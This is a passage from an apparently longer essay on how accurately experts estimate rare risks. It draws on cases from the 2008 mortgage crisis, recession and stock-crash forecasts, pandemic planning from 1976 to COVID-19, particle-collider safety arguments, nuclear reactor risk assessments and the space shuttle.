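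The collapse alone doesn't prove that 5% was too low. The information analysts had at the time is better evidence. Another bank's report called a national fall in prices a remote risk because prices had not fallen over any year since at least 1972. But if a slump had a 5% chance of starting in any given year, the chance of 33 years without one would still be 18%, and the chance of one starting in the next three years would be 14%. The 33 years without a slump were therefore compatible with a probability almost three times Lehman's. Analysts at a third bank pointed out in 2005 that prices had often fallen after adjusting for inflation.

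Standard & Poor's made the other mistake, underestimating the losses that a fall in house prices would cause. In September 2005 it tested its ratings against a scenario in which half the homes lost 30% of their value and the rest lost 10%, which was close to what happened. It forecast total losses of 5.8% and concluded that no investment-grade security would default or even be downgraded. Analysts at one of the banks forecast more than twice those losses in the same scenario. The difference matters to the owner of a top slice. If the lower slices absorb losses of up to 15% of the pool, for example, that owner loses nothing when total losses are 6% but loses money when they are 20%.

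### Mistakes, pay and pressure

The analysts may not have believed their own 5% estimate. In a comment on Gerardi and colleagues' paper, the economist Deborah Lucas argued that banks' research reports are a sales tool. Analysts recommend selling far fewer stocks than later fall in price, and a bank that published a high probability of a housing crash would in effect have been telling customers not to buy its mortgage securities. Lucas thought many investors must have known large losses were possible but had little incentive to avoid them.

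Bad incentives can produce the same behaviour as a false belief. Suppose a security earns an extra 1% in 95 years out of 100 and loses 30% in the other five. It loses 0.55% a year on average. A fund manager who receives a share of the gains but doesn't have to repay any losses will want to buy it, even if they know the odds exactly. An outsider who saw the purchase might conclude that the manager thought a crash was almost impossible.

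Löffler (2009) also doubts that the crisis exposed a failure of the standard methods. He suggests that risk managers either did not use the tools they had or were overruled by their bosses. Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 is consistent with any of these explanations.

Pressure can affect the risk figures as well as the decisions based on them. Danielsson and Zhou (2017) say in *Why risk is so hard to measure* that a bank can easily understate its value at risk on purpose without breaking any rules. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little capital of their own tend to choose less conservative methods of calculating it, which produce lower figures. Supervisors' penalties have the opposite effect. Before deciding that an expert has misjudged a risk, it therefore helps to know how a higher or lower figure would have affected the expert or their employer.

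### A missed recession is not a low probability

Economists are notorious for failing to foresee recessions. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, collected growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. These countries had 153 recessions, defined as years in which output fell. In April of the year before, the average private forecast showed a fall in output for only five of them. By October of the recession year, it showed a fall for 118.

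These were point forecasts of growth, so the misses do not by themselves show that economists underestimated the risk of recession. An economist who believes there is a 30% chance of a recession will normally still forecast growth, because growth is more likely. Even forecasters who knew the exact probability of a recession in every country could miss all 153 if that probability was always below 50%.

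Since 1968, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked American economists to state the probability that output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lahiri and Wang, 2006) compared the average answers with what happened up to 2004. Output fell in 14% of the quarters.

| Quarter being forecast | Average probability when output fell | Average probability when it didn't |
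| --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 56% | 14% |
| Next | 38% | 16% |
| Two ahead | 26% | 17% |
| Three ahead | 19% | 17% |
| Four ahead | 18% | 18% |

A year ahead, the economists gave the same 18% chance of a fall whether or not one was coming, so they could not tell the dangerous quarters from the safe ones. Their estimates were slightly above the historical rate on average, but with only six separate downturns in the data, that difference could easily be luck.

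An and colleagues considered whether forecasters miss recessions because they lack information or because they are afraid of looking foolish. They found that forecasters miss strong booms in much the same way, which gives some support to the first explanation. Forecasters at the International Monetary Fund also did no better or worse than those in the private sector, despite working for a very different kind of employer.

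Economists can also raise a false alarm together. In October 2022, economists surveyed by *The Wall Street Journal* put the probability of an American recession within a year at 63% on average, according to NAM's *Recession May Loom, Economists Say*. In another poll that December, 58% of business economists thought a recession in 2023 was more likely than not (Fortune, 2023). No recession came, but these forecasts were all about the same event, so they amount to a single test. Recessions are also fairly common, so forecasts of them are weak evidence of how well economists estimate probabilities near 1%.

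### Investors who expect a crash

Investors give a stock market crash a far higher probability than history suggests. Since 1989 the economist Robert Shiller has surveyed wealthy individuals and professional investors about the chance of a crash in the next six months like those of 28 October 1929 or 19 October 1987, when American shares lost about 13% and 23% of their value. *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2024) analysed 16,214 answers and found an average estimate of 19.3%. The historical frequency of such days implies about 1.7%.

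A few people give very high figures, which pull the average above the typical answer. *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Kim 2016), an earlier version of the research, reports a median of 10%, which is still about six times the historical rate. That rate is uncertain because it comes from just two days in about 59 years. The true chance could be as high as 6%, but even that is well below the median answer.

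The investors may have had a slower decline in mind. Goetzmann and colleagues therefore compared the answers with the prices of options, contracts that investors can use to insure against a fall in share prices. Option prices implied an average 6.2% chance that shares would lose at least 15% over six months, close to how often that has happened since 1926. The investors' average estimate was much higher, even though it was for a rarer event.

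Option prices can overstate how likely investors think a crash is, because people will pay extra for money that arrives when they need it most. Suppose everyone thinks a crash has a 5% chance, but values a dollar after a crash twice as much as a dollar at other times. Ignoring interest, a contract that pays $1 only after a crash will then cost about 9.5 cents. Someone who read that price as a probability would nearly double the investors' true estimate. The survey answers are therefore harder to defend, since they were higher than an option-based estimate that may already have been too high.

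The same gap appears for larger and slower falls. Clients of the investment firm Elm Wealth on average put the chance of a 30% fall in the main American share index within a year at 31%. Bankingnews reports that the firm calculated a chance of 8% from option prices.

Goetzmann and colleagues tested whether alarming words in Shiller's question had raised the answers. They showed 500 online workers different versions, some without the word "catastrophic" or the dates of past crashes, and found no significant differences. Investors who gave high probabilities were more inclined to recommend selling, so the answers were not purely random. But every version asked for a percentage, so the investors' answers, like the public's 5% for human extinction, may reflect worry rather than a precise belief.

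### Quiet times and recent shocks

In finance, people often seem to become complacent during a long calm and too fearful after a crash. There is good evidence for part of this. Kim found that investors gave higher probabilities of a crash after large falls in the market. Negative news articles strengthened the effect, while positive ones made no difference. NBER's *Why So Many Investors Believe Trouble Lies Ahead* (2016) adds that press coverage mattered more for non-professional investors.

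Investors may be right to raise their estimate of the chance of a crash after a fall, because large market movements tend to cluster. Goetzmann and colleagues therefore looked at events that carry almost no information about share prices. Investors who had recently had a moderate earthquake within 30 miles of them thought a stock market crash was more likely, while those who lived near a shop that had just sold a winning lottery ticket thought it was less likely. A disaster in a different field could affect an expert's estimates in the same way.

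The mortgage analysts also changed their minds quickly. In September 2007, one bank reported that house prices were near the bottom. By May 2008, after prices had fallen much further, the same bank expected another 15% drop within a year. In late 2024, after two years of strong gains in share prices, a record share of the investors in Shiller's survey put the chance of a crash below 10%, according to Apollo's *A record-high share of investors think there is less than 10% probability* (2024).

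But the cycle can't explain everything in the survey. Between 2000 and 2020, investors' estimates tended to rise, while the probabilities implied by options fell. The estimates also stayed above the option figures when markets were calm. Calm markets may make investors less afraid of a crash without bringing their estimates down to the historical rate. Recent shocks can explain some of the changes in those estimates, but not why they are so high in the first place.

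## The record in pandemics

In July 2018 Britain's new health secretary, Matt Hancock, received a briefing note on pandemic influenza. Officials put the chance of a pandemic in any given year at 3% and the deaths in a "reasonable worst case scenario" at 750,000, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024). The 3% was the chance of any flu pandemic starting, however mild, not the chance of one that would kill 750,000 people. The 750,000 was a number of deaths to plan for, and the note gave no probability for it. Once an outbreak has begun, experts also have to estimate how many people it is likely to kill.

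The 3% came from a count of the flu pandemics of the 20th century, which began in 1918, 1957 and 1968. In the full 2019 risk assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released in 2024, officials added the pandemic of 2009 and gave a range of 3 to 4%. Estimates based on so few events could be far off. If pandemics occur at random and there were three in 100 years, the true yearly chance could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 9%.

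If one flu pandemic in ten were as bad as the worst case, the chance of 750,000 deaths from flu in a given year would be 0.3%. A minister who thought it was 3% would overestimate the danger tenfold, even if both of the officials' figures were right.

### Why a mild pandemic doesn't refute a worst case

The swine flu pandemic of 2009 was far milder than the one Britain had planned for. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) pointed out that this did not change the risk of another pandemic or mean the next would be mild. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the British response that year, was uneasy about worst-case scenarios because people might mistake them for predictions.

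A mild pandemic is very weak evidence against a worst case. Say one expert thinks one flu pandemic in ten would reach the worst case, and another thinks one in 100 would. The first expert gives a mild pandemic a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%. After one mild pandemic, somebody who had found them equally credible should raise their confidence in the second expert only from 50% to 52%. Ten mild pandemics in a row, which would take about three centuries at the historical rate, would raise that only to 72%.

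The British worst case for flu also excluded any government action to reduce deaths. If a pandemic kills fewer people than the worst case, the virus may have been mild or the response may have worked. A critic can still show that a worst case is implausible, but only with an argument about viruses and medicine.

Estimates of the chance of a pandemic are easier to check, because a pandemic either happens or doesn't. Experts gave such estimates during scares in 1976 and 2005.

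### Swine flu in 1976

In early 1976, a swine flu virus infected as many as 500 army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey, making 13 ill and killing one. Experts feared it resembled the 1918 flu virus. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed what happened next in *The Swine Flu Affair* (National Academy of Sciences, 1978).

On 10 March a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of those present privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They didn't discuss these numbers at the meeting. Within days the CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. The health secretary, David Mathews, then told the budget director that "this virus will kill one million Americans in 1976".

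Mathews had merged the chance of a pandemic with its severity. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some committee members may have applied their private figure to each separately. Their chance of another 1918 would then be that figure multiplied by itself, which is 1 in 2,500 for someone who said 2% and 1 in 25 for someone who said 20%.

When Mathews asked for the probability, an official replied that it was unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg report that Sencer and another senior health official were proud of refusing to give a number. Mathews concluded that the chance was above zero, and that no politician could later defend doing nothing on the grounds that it was only 2% or 5%. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the programme in December.

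A numerical estimate of the chance of an epidemic might have led to a smaller vaccination programme. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) collected estimates from experts, including some of the committee's members, and analysed the costs and benefits of vaccination. Assuming a 10% chance of an epidemic and a cost of $1 per person, offering the vaccine to everyone did not give the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59% accepted the vaccine.

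We can't judge from the outcome whether the committee's private estimates were too high. A year without a pandemic was 98% likely if the true chance of one was 2%, and still 80% likely if it was 20%. The outcome is stronger evidence against Kilbourne's estimate. If "very likely" meant 80%, a year without a pandemic was four and a half times as likely under an estimate of 10% as under his.

Kilbourne's confidence came partly from a theory that pandemics follow a regular cycle. In *The New Flu*, their opening chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg quote an article in which Kilbourne noted that pandemics had come exactly 11 years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and warned of another by 1979. Like the seismologists at Parkfield, Kilbourne had inferred a cycle from a few dates. The next pandemic on the British list came in 2009, 41 years after the last. But that list omits 1946 and the mild "Russian flu"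 of 1977, which some experts count as a pandemic. Including 1977 would make the forecast look much better. The historical rate also depends on which outbreaks are counted.

### Bird flu in 2005

By 2005, experts were more worried about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had occasionally infected people. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from other fields at a meeting on pandemic flu that November. They asked how likely it was that H5N1 would start to spread efficiently between people within three years. The median answer was 15% among the medical experts and 60% among the others. Fischhoff (2006), in *Risk Communication for an Avian Flu Emergency*, adds that five of the non-medical experts and one of the medical experts said they had no idea.

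The two groups disagreed much more about the chance of an outbreak than about its death toll, for which they gave similarly dire forecasts. According to Carnegie Mellon's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006), the medical experts' median best case was 20 million deaths worldwide, and their median worst case was 180 million.

H5N1 did not begin to spread efficiently between people in those three years. This outcome was 85% likely if the medical experts were right and 40% likely if the non-medical experts were, so it favours the medical experts by about two to one. Fischhoff had already said in October 2006 that the non-medical experts had exaggerated the risk, but with two of the three years still to come, he could only have based that judgement on a comparison with the medical experts.

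The historical rate gives a better reason to doubt the 60%. A 60% chance spread evenly over three years is 26% per year, about seven times the officials' figure for all flu pandemics. Even the medical experts' 15% is about 5% per year for a single virus, still above that figure. They had some reason to go above the historical rate, since H5N1 was already infecting people, and a virus might spread efficiently for a while without causing a pandemic.

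*Deliberating the scientific evidence base for influenza transmission to raw milk consumers* (2025) notes that H5N1 has caused no pandemic in nearly three decades of sporadic human cases. If the chance of efficient spread had stayed at 15% in every three-year period, the probability of 20 years without it would have been 34%. At 60%, the probability would have been only 0.2%. The experts were talking only about the next three years, though, and may have expected the danger to change.

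A pandemic did arrive in June 2009, seven months after the forecast period ended, but an H1N1 virus caused it. *Factors Associated with Increased Risk Perception of Pandemic Influenza in Australia* describes the earlier consensus that another flu pandemic was almost inevitable and that H5N1 was the most likely cause. The experts were right to expect a flu pandemic but wrong about the virus. When an expert gives an estimate for one virus, it helps to ask for their estimate for all viruses together. If the two estimates are nearly the same, the first is probably too high or the second too low.

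### Forecasting the size of COVID-19

In April 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading through Britain, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public how bad the pandemic would get by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). For each of four quantities, respondents gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure.

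| Quantity | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it | Public whose range contained it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% | 10% |

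The experts' median for deaths was well under half the official count. Their ranges were also too narrow on all four questions, which is the usual fault of such ranges. The public did worse, and in two directions at once. They thought the disease was several times deadlier than it was, and that it would infect about one twenty-fifth as many people as it did. (The outcomes other than deaths are themselves estimates.)

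Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, and nearly half were statisticians. Only 19 were epidemiologists and one was a virologist, so the results may not apply to the specialists who advised the government. But forecasts in other early surveys were also too low. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that British health workers and the public both underestimated the scale and length of the pandemic in March 2020, though the health workers came closer. Recchia and colleagues also cite a German survey of the public. Deaths passed its median forecast for the end of the year within 16 days.

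A panel of American specialists did better once researchers combined their answers. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 41 experts in modelling infectious disease, with 15 to 22 taking part each week from February to May 2020. In five of the surveys, the panel forecast American deaths by the end of the year. Its central forecasts ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, below the reported total of 336,802. But on 16 March the panel gave a 45% chance to more than 250,000 deaths, so it had not treated the actual outcome as remote.

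The panel's ranges contained the final death toll in all five surveys. McAndrew and Reich built these ranges by averaging the experts' probability distributions, so disagreement made the ranges wider. If half of a panel is sure that deaths will be between 20,000 and 100,000, and the other half is sure that they will be between 200,000 and a million, at least half of the experts are badly overconfident. But the panel's combined range runs from about 20,000 to a million and may well contain the outcome. Combining the British forecasts in the same way might have corrected many of the misses, although the American panel also knew more about epidemics.

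The panel's short-range forecasts improved quickly. In the first four weeks, its median forecast of confirmed cases by the end of the week averaged about half the true number. Over the next nine weeks, the average error was 2.5%. By then the experts had more data, and they had seen how their earlier forecasts turned out.

Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic were often too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which only 37% of the published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven "best case" predictions exceeded the actual number. Forecasters may underestimate an epidemic while its growth surprises them, and overestimate it if they project that growth past the point where people bring it under control. The AI models that overshot in simulated epidemics made the second mistake. Two epidemics are too few to establish this pattern, but it is worth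 checking whether an expert's forecast assumes that governments and the public will respond.

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises three studies that compared people with computer models at forecasting flu and COVID-19. People tended to forecast cases better, but in the two COVID-19 studies a combination of models forecast deaths better.

### The pandemic that British planners left out

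Before COVID-19, the British government's risk assessments had separate worst cases for pandemic flu and for other new infectious diseases. The worst case for flu was 750,000 deaths in the 2014 and 2016 assessments and 820,000 in the 2019 assessment. For other new diseases, it was up to 200 deaths in the 2014 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has released. Officials based that figure on SARS, a coronavirus that caused outbreaks in several countries in 2002 and 2003, and assumed 2,000 casualties and a death rate of up to 10%. The public version, the *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2015), gave about 100 deaths and rated the likelihood of a new disease spreading to the UK as low.

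COVID-19 had killed 75,346 people in the UK by the end of 2020, according to the count Recchia and colleagues used. That is less than a tenth of the worst case for flu but more than 370 times the 2019 worst case for a new disease, which was again 200 deaths. Someone could therefore use the same plans to argue that officials had been far too pessimistic or far too optimistic.

The worst-case flu scenario also left out any countermeasures, while the worst case for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The Department of Health's *Emerging Infectious Disease*, part of the 2019 assessment, warned that an airborne disease would spread faster and make tracing harder. Another assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published in 2023, said that new airborne diseases could spread from person to person in a sustained way. But no scenario described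 such a disease reaching the scale of a pandemic.

In 2013, officials consulted an expert committee, which called a new disease "likely" but declined to estimate its probability or impact any further. The Department of Health then built its only scenario on SARS. As in 1976, the plan left out the experts' uncertainty. This is different from giving a coronavirus pandemic a low probability. If officials had written down 0.1% a year, a virologist could have challenged the figure, and a minister could have decided that even 0.1% justified some preparation.

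The omission hardly affected the overall probability. Adding COVID-19 to the British list gives five pandemics since 1918, or between 4% and 5% a year, which is close to the officials' 3 to 4% for flu alone. Experts can thus get the probability about right even when their list of dangers is badly incomplete. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that planners had given too little thought to what a different kind of pandemic would require, such as large-scale testing, tracing and isolation.

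Several witnesses told the Inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The Inquiry disagreed, because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause serious outbreaks. The Inquiry seems right, though neither disease had become a pandemic, and experts throughout the West had advised that flu was the greatest danger. The official who ran the government's risk assessments said her team lacked the capacity to plan for many scenarios. The UK government now lists a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen among the country's most significant risks.

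### How often a disease kills 1% of humanity

Counting pandemics since 1918 does little to show how likely one much worse than any of them is, so forecasters have to look further back. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes how forecasters did this in the 2022 tournament on existential risk. One question was how likely a natural pathogen was to kill more than 1% of the world's population within five years.

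Most teams started from a historical rate of 0.1% to 0.5% a year, usually 0.3% or a little more. They disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old records. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic between 2022 and 2100 is about 21%. But if that rate came from three epidemics in 1,000 years, the true chance could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%, even if the records were perfect.

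The forecasters' own estimates were much lower than 21%, with a median of 8.1% among the biorisk experts and 3.6% among the superforecasters. Most forecasters thought that vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance had made such an epidemic less likely. Some of the worst epidemics also happened when an old disease reached people with no immunity to it, as smallpox did in the Americas, and few populations are now so isolated. But faster travel, denser cities, ageing populations and changes in land use could increase the risk. The superforecasters' estimate is slightly below even the 5%, so it depends on medicine having reduced the risk a good deal.

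The experts were not more pessimistic at every level of severity. For a natural pathogen that kills at least 10% of humanity, the experts' median estimate was 0.85% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey that asked this question, so the small difference means little.

### Which way to adjust an expert's number

The absence of a feared outbreak is not alone a good reason to lower a specialist's estimate. If the true chances were 10% in 1976 and 15% in 2005, the chance that neither scare would lead to an outbreak was 77%. Rejecting a 15% estimate as too high would take 19 scares with that estimate and no outbreak after any of them. Estimates above 50% for a single virus are harder to defend, since both examples here were far above the historical rate.

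Those estimates all came from times when a virus had already alarmed people, so they don't show whether experts' numbers are too low in quiet years or for diseases that nobody has put on the list. The British omission suggests that underestimates are more likely in such cases. An expert's total for "a pandemic" should therefore include some probability for unfamiliar pathogens.

When experts forecast the size of an outbreak, it is safer to widen their range than to move their best guess, because their guesses were mostly too low for COVID-19 and often too high for Ebola. Even with the two flu scares, there are only four separate outbreaks to judge them by.

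## Allowing for mistakes and for selection

The seismologists who thought a magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku was practically impossible were relying on a false theory. Someone given a very small probability usually can't find such a mistake, but can allow for the chance that there is one.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to do this. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

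P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and it is the only one of these terms that an expert's calculation provides.

Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is one in ten thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe still happens is about one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is 0.001 × 0.0001, or one in ten million. Added together, these are about 100 times the report's figure, and nearly all of the total comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

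A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not an unfairly high estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, though most were rounding or copying errors.

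Checking the arithmetic may not catch the worst flaws. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from inside. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One worry was strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. In 1999 physicists put this risk at less than 2 in a billion per year for a collider at Brookhaven in New York State. They reasoned that similar collisions happen in space all the time and the stars have survived.

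Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion may well have been right.

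The last term of the formula, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is therefore hard to guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The table uses the same calculated risk of one in a billion and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance | Multiple of the calculated figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
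| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely disaster is if a safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. But nobody had justified a higher figure either. If a safety report is flawed, readers are left with whatever they would have believed without it, and many physicists would have put the chance of disaster far below 0.15%.

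Another objection is that the method would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel.

Adding a second, independent argument helps more than improving the estimate. The main study of black holes at the Geneva collider gave three reasons not to worry, each of which would still apply if the ones before it failed. If the three were fully independent and each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But they all rely on present-day physics, so the true chance is higher.

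### Reactors

Engineers have calculated the small risks of nuclear reactor accidents since the 1960s, and reactors have since run long enough to test those calculations. The usual method, probabilistic risk assessment, combines fault trees with estimates of how often each part breaks down. The first full study, the Rasmussen report of 1975, estimated that an American reactor had a 1-in-20,000 chance of a core melt each year.

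Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared the Rasmussen figure with the three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the calculated rate. If the Rasmussen figure had been right for every reactor, there would still have been a 4% chance of three or more accidents, so the record is evidence against the figure but doesn't disprove it. Only Three Mile Island was in the United States.

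Newer reactor designs have much lower estimated accident frequencies. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) collects estimates for three of these designs and compares them with the accident record, using a broader count that includes partial meltdowns and treats Fukushima's three reactors separately.

| | Chance per reactor-year |
| --- | --- |
| Core melt, Rasmussen report | 1 in 20,000 |
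| Core damage, three newer designs | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million |
| Core melts observed (3) | 1 in 5,000 |
| Damaged cores observed (8) | 1 in 1,900 |

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events, depending on how one treats Fukushima. On any of these counts, the observed rate is hundreds of times the calculated rates for the newer designs. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that the industry's method greatly underestimates the risk.

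The accidents happened at older reactors, so they don't directly refute the figures for the new ones. Raju argues that even exponential improvements in safety couldn't reconcile those figures with the record. The formula gives a more modest reason to doubt them. One maker calculated a risk of about 1 in 2 million for its design. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this calculation is badly wrong, in which case the design is no safer than past reactors, at 1 in 1,900. The overall risk is then about 1 in 170,000, or 11 times the maker's figure. The last term in the formula comes from the record of earlier reactors here, so it isn't a pure guess.

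The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is wary of such records. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, found published rates of core damage ranging from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 per reactor-year. They object that these rates treat very different reactors as identical, when the risk seems to vary more than tenfold among American plants alone. The highest rate also counts the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent, although one tsunami caused them all. These are good reasons not to apply a worldwide rate to a particular plant. They are weaker reasons to accept a low figure for the average reactor, because an average can cover reactors that differ widely. The commission itself said in 1978 that it did not regard the Rasmussen report's overall risk figures as reliable.

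The calculations seem to have failed mainly because they left things out. In 1966 General Electric put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at its reactors at one in a million, because three major systems would all have to fail and each failed once in 100 years. This assumes that the failures are independent. If a flood or something else disables all three systems in one year out of 10,000, the true risk is at least 100 times higher. Benjamin and colleagues argue that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl came from poor control-room instruments and human errors that the risk analyses hadn't covered. They count only Fukushima as a known kind of risk, which gives a rate of one in 15,000, close to the Rasmussen figure.

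Experts sometimes overestimated the dangers they listed. According to Siu and colleagues, early studies used expert judgement to estimate how often the events that set off accidents would occur, and those estimates were higher than later statistics. The total could still be too low if experts left other dangers off the list, as in the earlier example of a safety report.

### The space shuttle

NASA's managers officially put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100, according to *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, which the physicist Richard Feynman wrote for the inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster.

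NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two was 39% if the engineers' estimate was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was right.

Even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimated the risk of the earlier launches using 30 years of experience and NASA's latest risk model. According to collectSPACE, the study put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins*, the longer version of Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's paper, gives 1 in 12 for the first flight and lists what earlier analysts had said.

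| When the estimate was made | Chance of losing the crew on a flight |
| --- | --- |
| 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983, with more use of data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |
| Looking back at the first flight | 1 in 12 |

The shuttle became almost ten times safer over its life, so the later estimates describe a different risk from the early ones. The first two can be compared with each other, and the one that relied more on data was much closer to the actual risk.

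The retrospective figures may be somewhat too high. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, the chance of all 24 flights before *Challenger* returning safely would have been only 7%. The crews may have been lucky, but analysts who know how a machine failed may also overstate how likely it was to fail.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before the *Challenger* flight was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have shown. Engineers already knew about the seals that failed in the cold and the foam that broke off the fuel tank, the two faults that later destroyed shuttles. But earlier successes had made people overconfident, and Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights.

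New rockets are generally much riskier than established ones. Across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. From such records, Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the true risk of a new system is usually between two and ten times the calculated risk, with the largest multiples for novel technology built in a hurry. They would make no adjustment once a system has flown at least 125 times and its risk has levelled off. Most of their evidence comes from space flight, and even there the amount of hidden risk varies. The early Delta rocket, which reused proven parts from an older one, showed almost none.

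### Why the same doubt hardly changes 3%

A possible flaw matters most when the stated probability is tiny. The next table again uses a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw.

| Stated probability | After allowing for a flaw | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 100 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 10% higher |
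| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| 3% | 2.997% | 0.1% lower |

The 3% falls slightly because it was above the figure the reader would otherwise use. Ord and colleagues accept that their argument raises only very low estimates, and that the same doubt would lower a very high one.

An expert's estimate of 3% often rests on looser reasoning than a physicist's calculation, so a reader might give it a 30% chance of being badly flawed. If the reader would put the risk at 0.1% in that case, the overall figure falls to about 2.1%. If they would put it at 10%, the figure rises to 5.1%. The possibility that the expert is wrong is therefore no reason in itself to raise or lower the estimate. The reader first has to decide what they would believe if the expert's reasons were worthless.

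### Why the lowest estimates are too low

As the earlier example of misrated hazards showed, random errors tend to make the lowest estimates in a set too low.

James, Radchenko and Rava (2019), in *Irrational Exuberance*, simulated this with a large number of bonds whose true default risks were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The estimates were correct on average, but the bonds with an estimated risk of 0.1% had a true risk of about 0.4%, because some of those estimates were low by chance. The gap was fourfold partly because an even spread makes very safe bonds scarce. It would have been smaller if most of the bonds had been very safe.

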